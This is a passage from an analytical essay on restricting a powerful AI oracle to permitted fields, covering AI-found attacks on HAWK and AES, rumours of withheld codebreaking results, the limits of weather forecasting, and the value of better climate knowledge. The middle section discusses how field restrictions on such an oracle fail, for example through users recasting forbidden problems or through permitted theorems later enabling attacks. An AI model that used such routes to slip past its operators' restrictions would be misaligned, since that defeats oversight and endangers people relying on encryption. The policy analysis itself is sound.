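Faster matrix multiplication looks like the best candidate. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, both in running AI models and in scientific simulations. The school method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows and n columns. One of the October manuscripts claims a method whose steps grow only as n^2.25. But that describes how the work grows, and leaves out a fixed multiplier C, which may be enormous. The new method is faster than the school method only when

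C × n^2.25 < n³, or n > C^(4/3).

If C were a million (an invented figure), the new method would be faster only for grids with more than 100 million rows. A grid that size has 10^16 entries, which would take up about 40,000 terabytes at four bytes each. Commentators whom thezvi quotes have found no case in which the method is faster in practice.

The Navier–Stokes result has a different weakness, which is that the equations treat a fluid as continuous, whereas real water is made of molecules and cannot reach an infinite speed. Engineers already simulate flows without knowing whether the equations can break down in theory. Kovac reports in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that any applications may be years away, if they come at all. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* calls the problem "important but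 useless".

The gain from proving the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis may be small because people have long used it as an assumption. For example, a 1970s test for whether a number is prime is certain to give the right answer if the hypothesis holds. A proof would justify programmers' confidence in the test but wouldn't make it faster. A false Exponential Time Hypothesis could matter more. Researchers in fields such as databases and computational biology have used that hypothesis to argue that better algorithms for their problems don't exist, and they now have a reason to look for such algorithms. But the new method, like the one for matrices, may improve on existing methods only for problems far larger than any that arise in practice.

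The results have already been useful within mathematics. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and by August OpenAI could list five papers by other researchers that followed from it. One of them shows that a certain geometric problem cannot be solved quickly if a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. If the October disproof of the hypothesis holds, the stronger form is also false, and the paper no longer shows how hard the problem is. Hundreds of other papers depend on the hypothesis, so experts will have to work out which of their conclusions still hold.

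A few months is too short to judge the practical value of pure mathematics, which has often had no practical use for decades. But the record so far is evidence against the hope that a mathematical oracle would change ordinary life soon after it was switched on.

### How fast people can absorb the results

Before anyone can use a theorem, someone has to check it, understand it and work out what it can be used for. Computers now do much of the checking, but the other two steps still depend on a small number of specialists with limited time.

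Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his own area. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the summaries, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming to go through. The writing makes the material harder to get through. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Others were better, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he read were now more careful to cite other mathematicians.

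A rough calculation suggests that the model can produce mathematics much faster than specialists can understand it. If each of the 372 families took three hours of computing, the successful runs would total about 1,100 hours, or less than seven weeks for a single copy of the model. If one specialist needed a month to understand each family, understanding them all would take 31 years of work. The month is a guess, and many specialists can work at once. But a company can also run many copies of the model, and training a new specialist takes years.

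Some of this may be temporary, since a better model could write clearer proofs, answer a reader's questions and explain which ideas matter. But an oracle limited to pure mathematics could not tell an engineer what could be built with a theorem, because that is a question about engineering. The narrower the permitted field, the more of this applied work people must do themselves.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI helped to set up in September, surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September it published advice on making the results easier to absorb. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that when a human fully understands a result, that person should publish it and give talks on it in the usual way. If nobody fully understands it, the company should search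 the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper, and formalise it as far as possible. The company should also pay for efforts to understand the results, through existing non-profit bodies so that companies do not steer the research.

AGMAI also asked companies to name the model, publish the prompts and the cost of each result, and say how many problems of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve. OpenAI followed part of this advice. It gave the number of problems attempted, published many Lean proofs and promised money for workshops and conferences. But it did not name the model, and it withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. It also put the manuscripts in a repository it controlled, although AGMAI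 had asked for an independent one. The expert groups of 26 October also went against the panel's recommendation that companies not give chosen people first access to results.

These omissions make it hard to tell how capable the model is. OpenAI says a single AI agent produced nearly every paper in reply to a single prompt. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. Outsiders can check the proofs without the model, but not its success rate or how much human help it received. Anyone estimating the value of a restricted oracle from this release would need to know both.

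AGMAI mainly objects to companies testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use, and it asks them to stop. Releasing the model in full would meet that objection, but it would also give the public a system that answers questions in every field. A company could instead open the model to mathematical questions only. Number theorists could then ask about their conjectures, but an attacker could also ask it to factor a large number, which OpenAI's present arrangement prevents.

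## Codebreaking as a result of pure mathematics

Public-key encryption lets two strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a password. Its security rests on calculations that are easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, very slow to undo. RSA relies on multiplying two primes. Elliptic-curve systems, which protect Bitcoin wallets among other things, rely on adding a point on a curve to itself many times. Newer systems rely on lattices, regular patterns of points that can extend through hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has proved that any of these calculations is hard to undo. People trust them because good mathematicians have looked for a fast method for years without finding one.

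These problems all belong to pure mathematics, so a list of permitted sciences that includes all of mathematics also includes codebreaking. By the end of 2026, AI models had found new attacks on several ciphers, but none of the attacks worked against a system in use.

### The symmetry in HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two main attacks by Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public. The first is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a browser check that a website is genuine. Since 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been looking for additional signature schemes that would resist attacks by quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone built a large enough one. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review and, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI just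 cracked post quantum* (2026), was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine still in contention.

HAWK starts from a plain lattice, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in many more dimensions. The public key describes this lattice in scrambled form. The private key is the transformation that connects the scrambled version to the plain one, and anyone who recovers it can forge signatures.

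The attack uses a symmetry, a way of moving the lattice so that every point lands where another point was, as when graph paper is given a quarter turn. Some symmetries of HAWK's lattice are obvious and don't help an attacker. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a less obvious one would help if someone could find it efficiently, but nobody knew whether that was possible for HAWK. Mythos found one, which leaves an attacker far fewer possibilities to search.

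For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of operations needed to recover the key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion operations a second, that cuts the search from 585 years to less than five minutes. But HAWK-256 exists only for codebreakers to practise on, and the versions meant for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, remain impractical to attack. Restoring their intended level of security would have required doubling the key size, which would have removed much of the scheme's appeal.

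The process took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on managing the project. One copy of the model rejected the central idea as unworkable before another found a way to use it. A criminal group could afford that, and on this account it would need access to the model but not a lattice specialist.

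Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no working system was at risk. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew their candidate about 17 hours later, according to Qtonic Quantum, a newsletter on quantum security. Their withdrawal is better evidence that the attack is sound than Anthropic's description, because they had several weeks to look for a mistake and a strong incentive to find one.

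### AES and the benchmark

The second attack concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for two parties who already share a key. AES scrambles data by repeating the same operation, and the version Anthropic studied has ten of these rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos improved the best attack of its type on a seven-round version.

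Attacks of this type save time by computing a huge table in advance. At one stage the earlier attack had to try 256 values and look up each one. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same whichever of the 256 is correct, so one look-up is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the old one. It still assumes that the attacker can have 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under the unknown key. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than 90,000 times the age of the universe. The attack does not affect the full ten-round cipher.

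Mythos found this result in about a week, but two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. The same is true of a later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages, and Anthropic says the new one needs fewer than 2^30 and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer. A malicious user could also check an attack by running it, while someone with a proof would have to wait for a specialist to read it.

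Anthropic also worked with researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of many ciphers that others can use to measure how well AI models attack them. Its designers intend it for tracking the models' progress and testing new ciphers before anyone adopts them. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, the veteran cryptographer Schneier (2026) reproduces their summary, in which they report attacks they believe to be new and predict that AI may soon match the published state of the art and in places exceed it. He calls the results early but worth watching.

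### A theorem from 1997

An operator could respond by forbidding questions about ciphers and signature schemes. A filter could recognise names such as AES and HAWK, but the history of SIKE, another candidate, shows why that would not be enough.

In 1997 the mathematician Ernst Kani published a paper that counted certain curves. One of its theorems is about gluing two elliptic curves together to make a surface and then transforming that surface in a particular way. The result usually cannot be split back into two separate curves, and the theorem states exactly when it can. Kani's question came from geometry, and no cipher that existed at the time depended on the answer.

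Fourteen years later David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed a way to exchange secrets in which the private key is a path through a vast network of elliptic curves. The public key gives the curve at the end of the path and the positions of a few extra points that the other party needs. SIKE was based on this design. In July 2022 NIST moved it into a fourth round of evaluation, and later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it.

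They saw that the extra points made Kani's theorem usable against the key. An attacker guesses the first stretch of the secret path, glues two curves that depend on the guess into a surface, and transforms it. The surface splits as the theorem predicts if the guess is right, and almost certainly stays whole if it is wrong. Once a guess proves right, the attacker moves on to the next stretch, recovering the path piece by piece, much as yes-or-no answers recover a prime factor digit by digit. The smallest version of SIKE was broken in about an hour on a single processor core, and the largest in less than a day. The calculations were done in Magma, an algebra research package developed at the University of Sydney, as MyBroadband's *The hunt for quantum-proof Internet security* notes.

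This was an unplanned crossing, the use of an answer from a permitted field to reach a result in an excluded one. A reviewer who read Kani's paper in 1997 could not have marked it as dangerous to SIKE, because SIKE did not yet exist. An oracle allowed to do geometry but not cryptography could have proved the theorem without breaking its rule, and people could still have used the proof to develop the attack. Cryptographers now use the same theorem to build new signature schemes, so suppressing it would have spared SIKE but also deprived them of a tool.

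### What people suspected in November 2026

Mathematicians began to notice in autumn 2026 that the AI companies' long lists of new theorems contained very little cryptography. Kevin Buzzard, who had read some of OpenAI's October manuscripts, thought the companies were probably hiding such work or selling it to governments, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*, which relays a report in *The Times*. He inferred this from how little cryptography the companies had published, though Anthropic had published its attacks on HAWK and AES in July. Another possible explanation is that the companies had mostly been working through famous open problems, and lists of these rarely include finding a weakness in a particular cipher.

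The suspicion spread because of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), he commented on his blog on 24 November that he had heard many rumours of a fast factoring method at OpenAI, Anthropic or both, and soon added that a rumour is only a rumour. On 25 November he wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that the companies had one or more cryptographic "bombshells", but that he was much less sure what they were. On 27 November he said he had specific information that a theoretical advance would appear soon and would not endanger systems in use. He distinguished this from the more alarming rumours, about which he had no concrete information.

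Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός από Guardian και Axios* (2026) repeats warnings from the *Guardian* and Axios that AI might soon expose bank transfers and state secrets. Refresher's *Sú tvoje bankové prevody a e-maily stále v bezpečí?* reports, however, that Aaronson told the *Guardian* the discovery might equally be a proof that no shortcut exists, which would make encrypted data safer than people had assumed.

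Some mathematicians thought the danger was real even without a leak. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, told *The Times* that all public-key cryptography was at risk. He estimated that breaking it is mathematically no harder than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude had done the week before. Asked whether AI companies might already have dangerous results, he said he feared so. Marcus du Sautoy of the University of Oxford suggested that anyone who had broken a widely used system would do best to keep quiet and use it. Neither man claimed to have seen such a result. Scholze's comparison also assumes that a fast method exists, and nobody knows whether one does.

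In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, the consultant John D. Cook (2026) doubted that the recent proofs pointed to a hidden attack. He argued that proving something experts already believe doesn't break any cipher, because an attack needs a new idea. Cook has a good point about the Riemann Hypothesis, but he overstates the gap between proving theorems and finding attacks. Mythos had already supplied a new idea for attacking HAWK, and OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, if it holds, overturns something many experts believed. Cook himself saw no reason why lattices should be immune to new discoveries.

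CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’* reports that Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, had heard of three separate breakthroughs, one each in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE (a lattice problem behind some newer encryption). But he doubted that anyone had a complete break, according to The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026).

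Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, mentions that an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number. Claude helped coordinate the computers but did not invent a new method, and the number was far smaller than a 2,048-bit RSA key, which has 617 digits. On 25 November, Google published a new factoring algorithm that Aaronson considered important in theory but useless for breaking codes.

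### What Anthropic had found

On the evening of 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main paper describes how a quantum computer could solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST completed in 2024. This result is closest to the third of the three breakthroughs Guillemet had heard about.

The new method is faster than earlier ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses. OpenAI's method for multiplying matrices has the same weakness. According to Freedom Bunker's *Bitcoin Hit $58K On “AI Broke Encryption” Panic* (2026), the advantage appears as the lattice's ring dimension grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix that dimension at 256 and gain security by increasing a different number. Three researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*,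 2026) that an attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent researchers, reached the same conclusion as the company. It called the number of operations "galactic", according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), and thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices had fallen. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity, which makes encryption more efficient but may give attackers something to exploit. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in lattices without that regularity.

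This release fits what Aaronson said on 27 November. It does not confirm his stronger claim of two days earlier, but it does not refute it either, because a company with a practical attack on RSA would have good reason to leave it out. At the start of December, nobody had publicly shown a fast factoring method or a break of elliptic curves, and the only evidence for either was still second-hand reports.

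Anthropic's caution also did some harm. Members of the review group had the drafts from 16 November, two weeks before publication, and news of them leaked. Germany's cybersecurity agency began an urgent review. Bitcoin, which doesn't use lattices, fell to about $58,000, but it had been dropping all month, so the rumours cannot explain the whole fall. In The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asks why Anthropic allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to say that cryptocurrencies were safe.

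Restricting the oracle by field has an advantage here over deciding case by case, because silence about a single problem can lead people to infer, as Bostrom warned, that there is something valuable to hide. If the owners announce before switching the oracle on that it will refuse every question about ciphers, a refusal doesn't reveal whether it could break a particular cipher.

Google chose a middle course between publication and secrecy when it found a more efficient way for a quantum computer to break a common form of elliptic-curve encryption. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, explains that the company published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that the design exists without revealing it. Defenders then know that they should hurry, but the announcement is also an idea hazard because attackers learn that such a design is possible.

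### Trying to leave cryptography out

A rule of "mathematics without cryptography" needs a definition that people can apply to a question or a proof. The United States tried a similar restriction in 1981. Academic researchers had recently invented public-key encryption, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that open publication would help its targets. A study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, which the author could refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented, arguing that such restraints would damage civilian research.

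The arrangement worked well enough for papers that were clearly about ciphers. The NSA asked for changes to only a few of the papers it received, but it could do little when someone chose not to cooperate. In 1989 the agency objected to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, and the company agreed to hold it back. A reviewer passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

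Its greater weakness as a model for an oracle is that it depended on authors knowing that their work was cryptography. In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published a method for factoring polynomials, a standard task in algebra. The method's central step, which finds short vectors in a lattice, became one of the most useful tools for breaking codes. Nobody proposed building ciphers from elliptic curves until 1985. Even a careful official listing the sensitive parts of mathematics in 1981 would have left out lattices and elliptic curves, two of the subjects that matter most to cryptography today.

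An operator could set a broader restriction that excludes every branch of mathematics ciphers now depend on. That would remove most of number theory, the study of elliptic curves and lattices, and much of the theory of computation. It would exclude the Riemann Hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, along with many of the results that made the 2026 releases remarkable. The same rule applied in 1997 would still have allowed Kani's theorem, which then belonged to a part of geometry with no role in encryption.

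A narrower rule would forbid only particular problems, such as factoring large numbers or finding short vectors in lattices. Users could evade it by restating a forbidden problem as a satisfiability problem. The rule would also block a proof that factoring is hard, which is probably the result banks and governments would most want.

The boundary between codebreaking and pure mathematics is much easier to draw for ciphers like AES. Cook quotes the mathematician Ian Cassels, who called cryptography "a mixture of mathematics and muddle". AES and similar ciphers contain a great deal of muddle, because their designers deliberately mix up data in ways that have little pattern. A number theorist has no reason to ask about seven rounds of AES, so an operator can refuse such questions and lose hardly any mathematics. RSA, elliptic curves and lattices have much more structure, and the structure that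 attackers exploit also interests mathematicians, so keeping an oracle away from it would mean giving up a large part of mathematics.

Whoever screens an oracle's answers for codebreaking would see every attack first, and would be tempted to keep some secret and use them. The NSA had the same conflict of interest when it reviewed papers, since a weakness that stayed secret could help it read other people's messages. *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the agency worked against the security of private communications from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, while sometimes helping to secure particular systems. In the 2000s, the agency promoted an algorithm that it could defeat.

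### Finding the flaws first

Even if an oracle could be kept out of cryptography completely, doing so might be a mistake, because defenders need to know where their ciphers are weak. HAWK is the clearest example. If Mythos had been barred from the subject, NIST might have approved the scheme even though it was much less secure than its designers intended. Millions of devices could have relied on it by the time somebody else found the symmetry. Instead, Mythos found it before the scheme was approved, at a cost of $100,000, though the result disappointed the designers.

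Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, made this argument to NPR about the November papers. He said people with the best AI models should try to break encryption, because only surviving such attempts would make anyone trust it more. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal because NIST is still choosing among many new schemes, unless AI undermines every hard problem available to cryptographers and leaves nothing to switch to.

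Publishing also exposes false alarms. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack on an important class of lattice problems, and other researchers found a fatal error in about a week. A secret result gets no such scrutiny, so an agency that kept one to itself might rely on a mistake for years.

The argument is weaker once a cipher is in use. Let x be the number of years for which a message must stay secret, y the years that its owner needs to change to a new cipher, and z the years until an attacker can break the old one. According to a rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca, the owner is in trouble if

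x + y > z.

A hospital might need to keep records secret for ten years and take six to replace its systems. Because attackers can copy encrypted records now and read them later, the records are safe only if nobody can break the encryption for sixteen years. Defenders have usually assumed that this will become possible when someone builds a large quantum computer. An oracle that broke RSA on ordinary machines could make it possible immediately, and early warning would not protect messages that attackers had already copied.

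Changing ciphers is slow. Steven Murdoch of University College London told the *Guardian* that even the 2032 target for moving to quantum-resistant systems will be hard to meet. The review group advised organisations to continue that move, since breaking the older systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs. It also recommended hybrids, which combine two kinds of encryption so that an attacker has to break both, and systems whose owners can replace a failed cipher quickly. These measures reduce y and make a single discovery less damaging. They would also make it safer to let an oracle work on number theory, so permitting more fields depends partly on repairing the systems that the oracle's answers could break.

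In its July report, Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model finds a flaw that attackers could use immediately, and leaves the question to universities, governments and industry. The review group formed partly to advise on such disclosures. The group's first case was an attack nobody could carry out, so it has yet to decide whether to publish a practical one.

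## Weather and climate models

An oracle that answered only questions about weather and climate would be of little use to a codebreaker. It would need measurements, unlike an oracle for pure mathematics, which can work from axioms and reasoning alone. A forecast for next week depends on the state of the atmosphere today, including in places with no instruments.

### Physical models and learned models

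A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores a few numbers for each, such as temperature, wind and humidity. It uses the laws of motion and heat to work out how those numbers will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. Clouds are often smaller than a box, so modellers add formulas that estimate their average effect.

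The calculation needs a starting state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) estimates one by combining readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with its previous short forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

A climate model solves the same kind of equations as a weather model, adds the oceans, ice and land, and runs for decades. It can estimate how wet Junes in Paris will be by 2060, but not whether it will rain there on 3 June that year. Long-run averages can be estimated that far ahead because they depend much less on the starting state than on influences such as greenhouse gases.

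A learned weather model does without the equations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the usual design as

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t)),

where x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, NN is a neural network and the step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. Developers train the network on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather, adjusting it until its output is close to what actually came next. Feeding each output back in as the next input gives a longer forecast. Training takes a lot of computing, but each forecast then costs far less than one from a physical model.

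### What learned models achieved in 2025 and 2026

ECMWF began issuing daily forecasts from a learned model, AIFS, on 25 February 2025, and added a version that produces a range of possible outcomes on 1 July. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), AIFS is more accurate than the centre's physical model on most variables, with errors 5 to 15 per cent lower in forecasts several days ahead. An upgrade in May 2026 added ocean waves, and ECMWF reports errors in wave height about 10 per cent below the physical model's. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the upgrade also made some forecasts worse than the previous version's, most of all in the Arctic.

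In August 2026, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind released a tropical cyclone model for anyone to use. Its three-day forecasts are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026). In 2025, it helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica. One computer chip can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible paths for each storm.

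In September Google followed it with WeatherNext 3, a general model that gives hourly forecasts and takes in satellite data directly. RTTNews' *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model's rainfall forecasts are 60 per cent better than its predecessor's. Outside forecasters have had little time to check this. ECMWF's results are stronger evidence, because the centre runs both kinds of model every day and has no obvious reason to favour the learned one.

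Learned models have done less for climate. They are trained on past weather, and a much warmer world will produce weather unlike any in the record. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which learned models forecast unprecedented extremes poorly. Hybrid models are an attempt to avoid this problem. Google's NeuralGCM, published in 2024, uses physical equations for the large movements of air and a neural network for clouds and other small processes that modellers used to estimate by formula. It can simulate several decades when its users supply the sea temperatures, but its developers warned that it does not extrapolate to a substantially different climate. Its clearest practical success has been in seasonal forecasting. In 2025 the Indian government sent about 38 million farmers predictions of when the monsoon would arrive, based partly on NeuralGCM.

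A superintelligent oracle might do much better on climate, since it could both learn from records and reason about the physics of clouds. That would matter a great deal, because clouds are one of the main reasons climate models disagree about how much the world will warm.

### How far ahead anyone could forecast

Small errors in the starting state grow. If they double every τ days, then making the initial error k times smaller delays the moment when the forecast becomes useless by

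τ × log₂ k days.

If errors double every day and a half, a thousandfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by about 15 days, the time errors take to double ten times (2^10 = 1,024). A millionfold improvement would extend it by about 30. By this reasoning, people could forecast any distance ahead if they kept improving their instruments.

A day and a half is a fair figure for how long forecast errors take to double in large weather systems, though estimates have fallen over the years. Buizza (2010), in *Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error*, traces them from five days in 1966 to three in 1969 and 1.85 in 1982. For the winter of 2000/01, he cites 1.14 days at the start of a forecast and 1.42 a day later. At 1.14 days, the thousandfold improvement would extend forecasts by only 11 days. The estimates fell partly because newer models represented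 smaller weather features, in which errors grow faster.

In his 1969 paper *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz based his argument on how errors spread from small features of the weather to larger ones. An error in the position of a single cloud may spoil the forecast for a thunderstorm within an hour or so, and the thunderstorm then disturbs the larger system around it. Each doubling in the size of the affected features takes longer than the last. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz assumed, the time a doubling takes is proportional to L^(2/3), where L is the size of the features, so halving the size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

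Suppose the last stage, when the error reaches the size of a whole weather system, takes one day (an invented figure). The stage before it takes 0.63 days, the one before that 0.40, and so on. Better instruments add earlier stages to the start of this list, but the total never passes

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 days.

The first few improvements in measurement extend a forecast a good deal, and later ones hardly at all. Under Lorenz's assumption, even measuring the wind everywhere down to the millimetre would not extend a forecast beyond 2.7 days. The real limit is longer, partly because his assumption holds only for features smaller than about 400 km. Durran and Weyn (2016) point out that errors spread more slowly among larger features.

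Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated the limit with ECMWF's physical model. They ran sets of ten forecasts from six starting dates, once with starting errors of today's size and once with errors a tenth as large. Forecasts of large weather systems outside the tropics were useful for about ten days in the first case and for three to five days longer in the second. The growth of the errors closely fitted the equation

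dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a share of its maximum, a is the growth rate of large-scale errors, and b is the rate at which new errors arrive from small scales. Because of b, the error grows even if it starts at zero. When the team used the equation to project what would happen with far smaller starting errors, the forecasts lasted perhaps only hours or minutes longer. The thousandfold improvement would therefore buy about five days, not fifteen.

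Zhang and colleagues put the limit for forecasting large weather systems at about two weeks. The limit is under ten days for features smaller than 1,000 km and under three days for those smaller than 200 km. Other simulations have given limits of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

### A challenge from learned models

An experiment with GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, has made the two-week limit less secure. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting state of each of its forecasts for 2020 until the forecast matched the weather that had actually followed as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, and they cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent. A longer version of the procedure produced forecasts that were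 useful for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors in small features may affect large ones less than Lorenz thought.

Some of the improvement came from correcting GraphCast's own faults. The same adjusted starting states reduced the four-day error of Pangu-Weather, a different learned model, by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. GraphCast also lacks the process that is supposed to set the limit, in which tiny errors grow faster than moderate ones. *Missing the Butterfly* attributes this failing, which is common among learned models, to training data that leave out small and fast-changing features. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and shows no sudden growth of tiny errors. The version that advances one hour at a time was trained on much faster changes and does show something like it, but its forecasts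 are useful for only two days. Learned models may forecast well because they capture the average effect of small features without simulating them.

Vonich and Hakim's experiment can't show that the real atmosphere is predictable for a month, but it does give a reason to doubt that two weeks is a hard limit. More important for an oracle, they needed to know the later weather to find their starting states. A forecaster could simply apply in advance only the part of the adjustment that was the same all year, and that part reduced errors by just 1 to 2 per cent.

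A superintelligent oracle would face the same difficulty. It could extract more from existing measurements than people can, and might forecast several days further ahead. But many different states of the atmosphere would fit those measurements equally well. Lorenz (1975) noted that if observations can't identify the true state, there is no basis for saying which future will follow. The oracle's best answer for a date two months ahead would be a set of probabilities. These could still be very valuable, because slow changes in the oceans make some seasons wetter or hotter than usual, and farmers can use the probabilities to plan.

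### What better knowledge is worth

The largest published figure comes from *The $10 trillion value of better information about the transient climate response* (2015), in which the economist Chris Hope estimated the benefit of roughly halving the uncertainty about how fast the world warms, as measured by the transient climate response. This is the warming that has occurred by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, if its concentration rises by 1 per cent a year. Hope put the value at $10.3 trillion in 2005 dollars if the knowledge arrived in time to change emissions in 2020, and $9.7 trillion if it arrived by 2030.

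All of that value comes from changed decisions. In a simple case with invented numbers, the climate is equally likely to be mild or severe. Counting both the policy and the damage, weak action on emissions costs the world 2 units if the climate is mild and 20 if it is severe, while strong action costs 5 if it is mild and 9 if it is severe. A government that doesn't know which climate it faces should choose strong action, at an average cost of 7. One that knows can choose weak action in the mild case and strong action in the severe one, at an average cost of 5.5, so the knowledge is worth 1.5 units. It would be worth nothing if the government chose the same action either way.

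Hope's model assumes that the world adopts the best path for emissions and changes course when the science improves. Later events offer a rough test of this assumption. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, gave a likely range of 1.0 to 2.5 °C for the transient response. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 1.4 to 2.2 °C. This was close to the halving that Hope had valued, and it came at about the time he had assumed. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since set new records. They might have been even higher without the better estimate, but there is little sign that the world made a change of course worth $10 trillion.

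Estimates for weather forecasts are smaller, and more believable because people are known to act on forecasts. Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine compared twelve years of US temperature forecasts with death records. They found that more people died when a hot or cold day turned out worse than forecast, and calculated that forecasts 50 per cent more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year. This assumes that people would respond to better forecasts as they did to the old ones, but they might well respond more once they learned to trust them.

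Cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years and caused $1.4 trillion in losses, according to ETV Bharat. That averages 14,000 deaths and $28 billion a year. If an extra day's warning prevented a tenth of the deaths (a guess), it would save 1,400 people a year. It would reduce property losses less, because buildings can't be evacuated. A better forecast alone may also not save the many victims who live where warnings arrive late or there is no shelter.

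Prediction also does not cut emissions. An oracle that knew exactly how much the world would warm could tell governments how urgently they needed cheaper batteries or a way to make steel without coal, but chemists, materials scientists and engineers would have to invent them. The oracle could make modest contributions of its own, such as helping grid operators plan for changes in the wind. If a list of safe sciences includes climate modelling but not energy or materials research, the oracle can do little to help limit warming.

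### Poison, rain and sunlight

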